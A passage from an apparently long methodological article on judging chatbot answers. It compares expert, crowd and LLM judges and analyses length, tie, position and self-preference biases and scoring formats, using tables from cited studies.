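Part of the professionals' advantage came from the study's design. Three professionals rated each passage but only one crowd worker did, and the people who marked the errors were also professionals. But with 2,000 passages in each set, having three times as many ratings probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 18 reversed pairs against none. Translation demands more skill than many chatbot questions do, so crowd workers should come closer to experts on everyday questions like those of LLMEval-1 than on academic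 ones like those of LLMEval-2.

### Two panels and one LLM judge

The choice of panel can also determine whether an LLM judge seems to work. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), two panels rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 programs had written for each of 100 news articles. One panel was three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarization. The other was crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, five per summary, each with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. Both panels had the same instructions and scored each summary from one to five on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

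The two panels' average ratings had a correlation close to 0. For example, in one summary of a story about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd workers 3.4. Another summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, because its facts were right. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues observed that crowd workers tended to give similar scores on all four criteria.

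Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had the language model Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average:

| Criterion | LLM judge and experts | LLM judge and crowd workers | Experts and crowd workers | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
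| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher with only the expert ratings would conclude that the judge works fairly well, while one with only the crowd ratings would conclude that it is useless. A more capable judge would not have changed the second conclusion. Narayanan tried six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

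Estimating each panel's reliability, the usual check, would not have revealed the problem. Reliability is the correlation expected between a panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of the same kind. It was 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd panel and 0.71 to 0.96 for the expert panel, depending on the criterion. Both are good, but reliability shows only that a panel's members agree with each other, and they can agree while rating something other than what the researcher wants to know.

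Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in the ratings depended on which program had written the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowd workers, which is what chance alone would produce. Ranking the 16 programs by the crowd workers' ratings would therefore have given an essentially random order. This calculation is a useful test for any panel meant to rank chatbots, although a panel could pass it and still be rating the wrong thing.

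It is unclear what the crowd workers were agreeing about. The summarized article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings. Given the ratings' reliability, this leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation that the workers shared but that depended on neither the article nor the program alone. Narayanan ruled out summary length as the explanation. The workers' habit of giving similar scores on every criterion doesn't explain it either, because their overall scores also had almost no correlation with the experts' overall scores (0.07).

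A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the crowd ratings were matched to the wrong summaries of the same article in the published data, the workers would still agree with each other, and their ratings would still vary by article but not by program. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the test on other data. Narayanan used one dataset because few others include separate ratings from two panels.

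Only the experts had a second round of rating. Fabbri and colleagues asked them to reconsider ratings that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and let them see each other's scores. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers reached 0.49, which was higher than the experts' agreement before the second round. That round may have corrected mistakes, but it may also have led some experts to adopt their colleagues' opinions. Narayanan concludes that the two panels are not interchangeable, but does not conclude that the experts are right. The examples from the royal guard story do favor the experts, since anyone can verify those errors.

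Crowd workers also did worse than language models in a study of labeling, a task related to judging. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 U.S. crowd workers each labeled 20 texts from earlier studies. They agreed with other human annotators less often than language models did, on both easy and difficult tasks.

### Standards that rise over time

The same people may judge differently a year later. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Arena voters can choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. The researchers used the 1,260,967 votes on pairs in which both models were fixed versions, so model updates could not explain a change in the verdicts.

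For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast given that the share averaged 17.1% across the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise came partly from new voters with higher standards and partly from existing voters becoming harsher. Among voters active for at least a month, the same voter's share rose by 1.90 points a month. Among newcomers, the share on the first recorded vote was 1.25 points higher for each month later they arrived. The researchers identified voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be several people.

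Harder questions are another possible cause. After the researchers adjusted for language, difficulty, length and other features of the conversation, the increase was still 1.57 points a month, and it was 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. The data did not include the text of the questions, so the researchers could not rule out changes in the questions that these features do not capture. They also could not tell whether voters had begun to expect more or had become better at noticing flaws.

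Judgments of which answer was better changed much less. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were few votes and few models. Rankings based on comparisons therefore seem fairly safe from rising standards, at least once a site has plenty of votes.

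Star ratings are probably more vulnerable, because a judge who gives stars also has to decide how good an answer must be. Chen and colleagues did not test star ratings, but if the same drift applies, a chatbot that averaged 2.8 stars in May 2023 would receive fewer stars for the same answers today. Researchers who want to compare ratings from different years could have each new panel also rate some old answers. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction to the Arena votes, using the other pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month and subtracting this from each model's results. This reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

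### Crowd workers who use AI

Crowd workers can now ask a chatbot to do the task for them. If many do, a researcher who compares an LLM judge with crowd workers is partly comparing it with another language model, so high agreement no longer shows that the judge agrees with people.

Most of the evidence on AI use by crowd workers comes from surveys with written answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two crowdsourcing services in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted in an answer to every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific, a service aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, and the samples were small, but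 the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Asking people not to use AI helps only sometimes. When Xu and Malkin asked this of Prolific participants, they found no suspected cases. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used AI despite being asked not to. Self-reports are also unreliable. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to using AI, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used it for open-ended questions.

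Researchers disagree about how often programs complete entire surveys without a person. Andrew Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten services. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most of the automated respondents resembled older bots rather than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven services failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

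The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, employs two of its authors and supplied the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The low figures therefore need independent confirmation, but both studies found large differences between services.

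These results do not show how many crowd workers use AI to judge chatbots. A judge only has to click on a verdict, so there is no pasted text to reveal AI use. Clicking also takes so little effort that some workers may click carelessly instead of using AI. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice question about the survey correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the others. Several chatbots answered the same question correctly, so these participants had probably used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

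Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than AI did. Screening out poor work can remove much of the price advantage of crowd workers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. The students were also more accurate, at 80.8% compared with 68.5% for the remaining crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

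## Length, ties and answer order: where model judges differ from people

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something other than the quality of the answers. Order is a clear example, because swapping two answers makes neither better. Length is less clear, because a longer answer often explains more, and people tend to like that, as the public votes in *BLEUBERI* showed. An LLM judge that usually picks the longer answer may therefore be judging well. The preference is a problem if the judge rewards text that adds nothing, or rewards length more than people do on the same answers.

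### LLMEval's length table

Zhang and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on this point. From the pairwise comparisons of LLMEval-1, they took those in which the two answers differed in length by at least 100 or at least 300 characters, and counted how often the longer one won:

| Judge | Difference in length | Longer answer wins | Draw | Shorter answer wins | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
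| People | 100 or more | 46.4% | 43.4% | 10.2% | 70,057 |
| GPT-4 | 100 or more | 73.3% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 16,612 |
| People | 300 or more | 51.4% | 39.8% | 8.8% | 28,562 |
| GPT-4 | 300 or more | 78.8% | 7.6% | 13.6% | 7,114 |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 has a stronger bias toward long, wordy answers than people have. At 300 characters it picked the longer answer in 78.8% of cases and people did so in 51.4%. But GPT-4 also picked the *shorter* answer more often than people did, which a stronger taste for length would not produce. It picked both more often because it rarely called a draw. Without the draws, the gap disappears:

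| Difference in length | People pick the longer answer | GPT-4 picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 82.0% (32,534 of 39,662) | 80.3% (12,183 of 15,172) |
| 300 or more | 85.3% (14,679 of 17,202) | 85.2% (5,606 of 6,576) |

The table is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 is less willing to declare ties than that it has a greater taste for length.

The LLMEval results don't rule out length bias in GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 gave the same verdict as people wherever people picked a winner. At 300 characters, it would then have picked a winner in a further 32.2% of comparisons, all of which people called draws, and the longer answer would have won 85% of these. If people had been forced to choose in those cases, they might have favored the longer answer just as often, or they might have split evenly. An even split would mean that GPT-4 was using length to break ties. LLMEval can't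 show how people would have split, because everyone who compared answers could call a draw.

Careless voting may also have affected the human figures. Voters could choose "Tie" or "Both are bad", and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether "draw" covers both. If it does, people clicking at random would record a draw half the time and split their other votes evenly between the longer and shorter answers. Removing those votes would lower the human draw rate and raise the human preference for longer answers, perhaps above GPT-4's.

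### How often people and models declare ties

A more recent model called ties just as rarely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 battles from Search Arena, an offshoot of Chatbot Arena for chatbots that search the web. Visitors had called 20.5% of these battles a tie and rated both answers bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25%.

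In the published counts, when a visitor had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in about 66% of battles, the other answer in 32% and a tie in 2%. When a visitor had called a tie or rejected both answers, GPT-4.1 declared a tie only about 9% of the time and picked a winner in the rest.

Part of the difference in tie rates comes from the instructions. GPT-4.1's prompt had no option for two bad answers and described a tie narrowly, as two answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information. Instructions can also lower the human tie rate. Zheng and colleagues asked their experts on MT-Bench to use the tie button "sparsely". A fair comparison of tie rates would give people and the model the same options and instructions.

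Even with identical instructions, models differ in how often they declare a tie. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When "Equal" was offered as a third verdict, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used it, while other judges used it for up to 26% of their verdicts.

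Ties affect the size of a chatbot's lead. In LLMEval-1, where a draw counted as half a win, the 12 chatbots scored between 0.35 and 0.70 when people judged them, and between 0.25 and 0.89 when GPT-4 did.

### Controlled tests of length

A controlled test of length bias needs pairs in which one answer is longer but adds no information. It also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better, because otherwise a judge that always picked the shorter one would look perfect. People should judge the same pairs, to show whether they also find the extra text useless.

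In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the old one, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). This crude repetition rarely misled GPT-4, but chatbots usually pad their answers more subtly, and the test had no human judges for comparison.

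Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used subtler padding on five judges from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter:

| Judge | Score on padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
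| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, so none of them simply preferred short answers. It is hard to say that LLM judges share one length bias, because three of them clearly favored padding and the other two did not. Claude's −0.12 means only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, which may be chance. No people judged the padded pairs, and some readers might find the elaboration helpful.

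In a smaller test that included people, Soumik compared plain-prose answers with markdown versions of the same content, which used headings, lists and bold type. On 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, 53%. The sample is small, but a gap of up to 40 points is large. Since formatted answers are often longer, a preference for lists and headings could be mistaken for a preference for length.

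Direct comparisons of people and models on real answers are rare. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a preference for longer answers of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in LLM judges, so the models' preference was only about four points stronger. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, found a weak preference for longer answers in two LLM judges. The correlation between relative length and the judge's preference was 0.13 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.14 for Qwen3.8-27B.

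Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, the correlation between verdict and difference in length never exceeded 0.011. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen since 2023, but warn against generalizing from one prompt and one measure. At least in LLMEval, people usually pick the longer answer when they pick a winner, so a judge that agreed with them should show a clear positive correlation. The values near zero for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, may therefore be due more to how the correlation was calculated than to how the judges behave.

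One remedy for suspected length bias is to make the answers equally long. Zarei and colleagues had each model revise its summary until it came within 10% of a target length. Excluding ties, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons before the revisions and 57% after. We can't attribute the whole drop to length bias, because the longer drafts may have been more informative and the revisions may have changed the content.

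Evaluators can also analyse pairs of similar length separately. In *MeditronFO*, restricting the comparison to answers within 20% of each other's length lowered one chatbot's win rate from 58.8% to 56.9% with Gemma as judge, and from 52.8% to 48.1% with Qwen. With Qwen, that chatbot fell behind its opponent, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Another option is to adjust the results afterwards. Soumik cites length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024), which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This kind of adjustment can overcorrect if the better chatbot writes longer answers because it has more to say.

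Human labels help to separate the two explanations. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1, while one that made mistakes at the same rate in both cases would score 0, however many longer answers it picked. The same calculation for GPT-4 on LLMEval-1 would show more than the published counts do, because the counts do not link people's and GPT-4's verdicts on the same pair.

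### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. To make this test hard, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, so that the two answers were nearly equal in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, favored the first answer in 30% and favored the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and both strongly favored the first answer.

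Answer order matters less when one answer is clearly better. When comparing answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 98.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Its consistency was also higher on questions in mathematics and coding (86%) than in the humanities (36%).

Later studies give very different figures for newer judges. The highest for a recent flagship model come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on two collections of long answers:

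| Source | Judges | Answers | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two by the same chatbot | 35% |
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models from 2024 to 2026 | MT-Bench | 3.5% to 18.9% |
| Norman and colleagues | The same 17 models | JudgeBench | 2.0% to 38.0% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | Summaries of similar length, no ties allowed | 24% to 53% |
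| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-5.2 | Long answers, two collections | 46.0% and 55.6% |

If ties are not allowed, a judge that picks at random will change its verdict on half the pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. GPT-5.2 was no more consistent than this on long answers, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts on both of Norman and colleagues' tests. These rates depend partly on the judge and partly on the answers being compared. MT-Bench's chatbots varied widely in quality, and Brocai and Becker found that position bias occurs mostly when two answers are close in quality. A low rate on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be consistent when comparing today's leading chatbots.

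Soumik concluded, more optimistically, that position bias is now negligible, after showing judges two identical answers. This test is too easy, since Zheng and colleagues reported that even the judges of 2023 always called identical answers a tie but were badly biased when the answers differed slightly.

The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders in 794 cases and the first in one. Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt can reverse the direction. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Evaluators therefore can't correct for position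 bias by assuming that judges favor the first answer.

Answer order seems to affect people less than it affects model judges. *MTalk-Bench* measured a position preference of 1.8% in people, which it calls minimal, and 4.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B, it gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between runs. Yet it was the most biased of their 21 judges. Its win rate for one position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% an unbiased judge would give.

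The usual remedy for position bias, which Zheng and colleagues used on MT-Bench, is to judge every pair in both orders and call contradictory verdicts a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. It also changes what a tie means, since a person who calls a tie finds the answers equally good, whereas the judge has picked each answer once. For large evaluations, Zheng and colleagues also suggest judging each pair once, in a random order. Position then gives no chatbot an advantage on average, but it still adds noise.

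A judge's measured agreement with the labels can depend heavily on how contradictory verdicts are scored. Soumik tested GPT-4o on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. Judging both orders lowered its agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. Soumik advises against swapping on such data because it discards correct verdicts, but the loss comes from counting every tie as an error. If a tie earned half a point, as in a points system, a judge that was right in one order and wrong in the other would score the same on average as with a single random order.

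Changing the prompt may prevent some contradictions. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by including three examples of good judgments, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. Zarei and colleagues found that adding "Equal" as a possible verdict, alone, made the judges less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because they gave "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

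The "Equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries and then compared them on one criterion at a time. Adding both the option and the analysis to judging by criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But much of this consistency came from ties. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both for only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts, so it is unknown whether people would also have found most of those summaries equal.

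### Judges and their own answers

An LLM judge may also favor its own answers or those of a related model. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and people gave to six chatbots on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other chatbots, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to determine whether the judges were biased toward their own answers.

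If GPT-4 rates its own answer above Claude's, it may recognize its own style, or its answer may be better in a way that people overlooked. More data of the same kind would not separate these explanations. A researcher would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which Zheng and colleagues considered too difficult.

LLMEval has the same limitation, and its results conflict on whether GPT-4 favors OpenAI's answers. In the pairwise comparisons of LLMEval-1, GPT-4 gave itself a score of 0.89, compared with 0.70 from people, and gave GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, 0.82, compared with 0.64. GPT-4 declared fewer draws than people did, which pushes all scores away from 0.5, but the score of Baichuan-7B-Align, which people ranked third, rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. This could be a preference for OpenAI's answers. LLMEval-2, where GPT-4 graded each answer separately,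 shows no sign of such a preference. GPT-4 scored itself 2.8 points out of 100 higher than people did, which is less than the average increase of 3.8 points across the 20 chatbots. The largest increase, 7.9 points, went to Claude, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

Evidence on later judges is also mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as showing that LLM judges favor their own output. But Zarei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120b both to write summaries and to judge them, and found that it did not favor its own summaries overall compared with the other three judges. In Han and Kim's study, the two judges that placed Claude Opus 4 three ranks too high were also Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, another Claude judge, can't have made the same error, because that would reverse at least three pairs of chatbots and its ranking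 reversed only two. Having the same maker as the chatbot is evidently not enough to make a judge overrate it that much.

A judge's preference for its own style cannot favor either side of a comparison if the same model wrote all the answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compared ways of supplying a chatbot with documents, used GPT-5.1 both to write all the answers and to judge them. As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 80 of the same answers for faithfulness to the documents. Its average was 0.860, close to GPT-5.1's 0.879.

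This design doesn't work for ranking different companies' chatbots. For that, an evaluator can use judges from several companies and check whether each judge ranks its own company's models higher than the other judges do. If one does, the evaluator can exclude it from comparisons that involve those models.

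## Scoring answers separately or comparing them, and the choice of scale

Scoring answers separately removes position bias because the judge reads one answer at a time and has no first or second position to favor. However, the judge must apply the same standard to every answer, which comparisons don't require.

### What each format asks of a judge

If a judge gives one chatbot's answer two stars and later gives another chatbot's answer three, the scores show that the second answer is better only if the judge was equally strict both times. Evaluators try to keep judges consistent by describing each level in words. For accuracy, Zhang and colleagues defined one star as completely wrong, two as partially correct and three as completely correct. These definitions make the ends of the scale clear, but the middle level covers both an answer with one small error and an answer with only one true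 sentence.

In a pairwise comparison, a strict judge and a lenient judge can agree on the winner even if they would have given the answers different scores. But a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Pairwise verdicts can violate this rule, a problem that separate scores avoid because numbers have a fixed order. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) checked the verdicts of two Llama 3 models for such contradictions and found them in 10.8% of samples for the model with 8 billion parameters and 7.6% for the one with 70 billion.

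Ranking three answers at once would require fewer comparisons, but the third answer can affect how the judge orders the other two. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced the third answer, the same two models reversed the order of the other two answers in 7% to 17% of cases.

The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of chatbots. With the 20 chatbots and 480 questions of LLMEval-2, scoring every answer separately would have taken 9,600 gradings, and comparing every pair would have taken 91,200 comparisons. Adding a chatbot requires one more grading per question if judges score answers separately, but one comparison per question with every chatbot already in the test if they compare them. Evaluators can skip some pairs if their ranking method can handle the missing comparisons.

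In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues timed participants as they judged eight texts by four language models. Scoring the texts separately took 26 minutes on average, and comparing all 28 pairs took 61. Three of the five people interviewed about the comparisons found them tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. The researchers estimated that a reliable comparison of the four models would need 32 participants and €169 with separate scores, or 299 participants and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. These estimates are rough because the study was small, but the gap between them is very large.

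Popp and colleagues tried two other methods, asking yes-or-no questions about each text and picking the best and worst of four. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last by every method. Llama-2-70B came second and Luminous-Base third when people scored the texts separately, but the order was reversed when they compared pairs.

### LLMEval's rank correlations

Zhang and colleagues calculated how similar the rankings from the different settings of LLMEval-1 were. The last column converts each Kendall's τ into reversed pairs of chatbots, out of 66:

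| Rankings compared | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's stars and people's comparisons | 0.938 | 0.839 | about 5 |
| GPT-4's stars and GPT-4's comparisons | 0.965 | 0.878 | about 4 |
| People's stars and GPT-4's stars | 0.949 | 0.839 | about 5 |
| People's comparisons and GPT-4's comparisons | 0.902 | 0.787 | about 7 |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 agrees better with people when both give stars (0.949) than when both make comparisons (0.902). The difference amounts to about two pairs of chatbots. A rough 95% interval shows how uncertain it is. The quantity

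z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/3 for 12 chatbots. A correlation of 0.949 gives z = 1.82. Adding and subtracting 1.96/3 and converting back gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.99. For 0.902 the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.97, so the two overlap almost entirely.

One format may still be better even though the intervals overlap. Both correlations involve the same 12 chatbots, so they share some error, and the difference between them is less uncertain than the intervals suggest. An exact test would also need the correlations between one judge's stars and the other's comparisons, which the table doesn't include. Stars may be better, but the published figures aren't enough to establish it.

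Even a real difference might not come from the format, because different people gave the star ratings and made the comparisons. Careless votes by the public would make the order of chatbots close in quality less reliable and lower the correlation with any other ranking. The formats also measured quality differently, since the star ratings covered five criteria separately and the comparisons recorded only an overall verdict.

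The clearest evidence about format is how closely GPT-4's star ratings agree with its own comparisons, since the judge is the same. Switching from stars to comparisons reversed the order of only about four of the 66 pairs. The chatbots varied widely in quality, so a test of chatbots closer in quality might have produced more reversals.

GPT-4's accuracy seems to contradict this, at 0.908 for stars and 0.688 for comparisons. Zhang and colleagues took the gap as a sign that GPT-4 disagrees with people more when comparing answers. But accuracy here means closeness to the average verdict, which may be easier to reach with stars. In a comparison, a judge who picks a winner where the others see a draw can easily count as wrong.

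GPT-4 often picked a winner where people called a draw. Among answers that differed in length by at least 100 characters, people called a draw in 43.4% of their verdicts and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Even if GPT-4 had agreed with people whenever both picked a winner, its verdicts would have differed from theirs about 35% of the time, slightly more than the 31% of its comparisons that counted as incorrect. The shortage of draws could therefore explain most of GPT-4's low accuracy. It would not necessarily have changed the ranking much, because extra wins for the chatbots that people also favored leave the order as it was.

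### The same question on MT-Bench

By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, with ties counted, GPT-4 matched the experts' votes more often when it compared answers (66%) than when it scored them separately (60%). Without ties, both methods matched the votes 85% of the time.

Scoring answers separately produces a tie whenever two get the same score, even if the judge would prefer one when shown both. This method produced more ties on MT-Bench than comparing the answers did. GPT-4 and the expert both picked a winner in 58% of votes with separate scores and 64% with comparisons. In the remaining votes, where at least one of them called a tie, they agreed about a quarter of the time with separate scores and about a third of the time with comparisons.

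The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they compared GPT-4 with different kinds of human judgment. In LLMEval, people and GPT-4 used the same format each time. The MT-Bench experts always compared pairs, so only GPT-4's comparisons had the same format as the human votes. MT-Bench is better controlled, since the experts were the same in both tests, but it shows only how well each format predicts people's comparisons. If the experts had given scores, GPT-4's scores might have agreed with them more closely.

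### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people's own ratings and comparisons match. They had the small language model Alpaca-7B answer each of about 5,200 instructions five times. People and GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of answers to the same instruction, with "equal" as an option. GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into winners and ties and checked them against the comparisons, for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5:

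| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scoring answers separately and comparing them directly gave different results about 60% of the time. In most of these cases, only one format produced a tie. But when people picked a winner in both formats, they picked the same one only about two-thirds of the time.

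People disagree even when they all use the same format, so the change of format doesn't necessarily cause the contradictions between ratings and comparisons. The researchers compared one annotator's pairwise verdicts with the majority verdict of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit if only one side had called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons agree 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1% of the time. A majority of three is steadier than a single verdict, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the contradictions are probably to be expected when people judge answers of similar quality, and here the same model had written all of them.

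A difference between the formats would be more convincing if it survived averaging over many answers. A second experiment suggests that it can. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca-7B, each of which wrote 64 answers to a question and let a reward model choose one. One reward model had learned from GPT-3.5's ratings and the other from its comparisons. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new questions. The table shows how much each version raised Alpaca-7B's win rate:

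| How people judged | Version trained on ratings | Version trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The version trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared answers but trailed by 0.7 points when they rated each answer separately. The pattern was the same when GPT-3.5 was the judge. With 553 questions, a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, and a gap of 5.9 points is close to the limit of what chance would explain. The experiment therefore shows that a modest lead can appear in one format and disappear in the other, but not that the format reversed the order.

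Why this happens is unclear. Bansal and colleagues say their annotators gave dense answers higher ratings but preferred accurate answers in comparisons. But in one of their examples, people chose the denser answer when comparing and gave it a lower rating when scoring answers separately.

### Which format is easier to mislead

For LLM judges, style is a likely cause. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer four judges preferred in each pair from MT-Bench. They then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts, numbers or mistakes. They counted a changed verdict if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. They ran this test once with comparisons and once with separate scores from 1 to 7.

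In another test, the judges had to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program had checked that both answers in each pair followed all three, so the right verdict was a tie:

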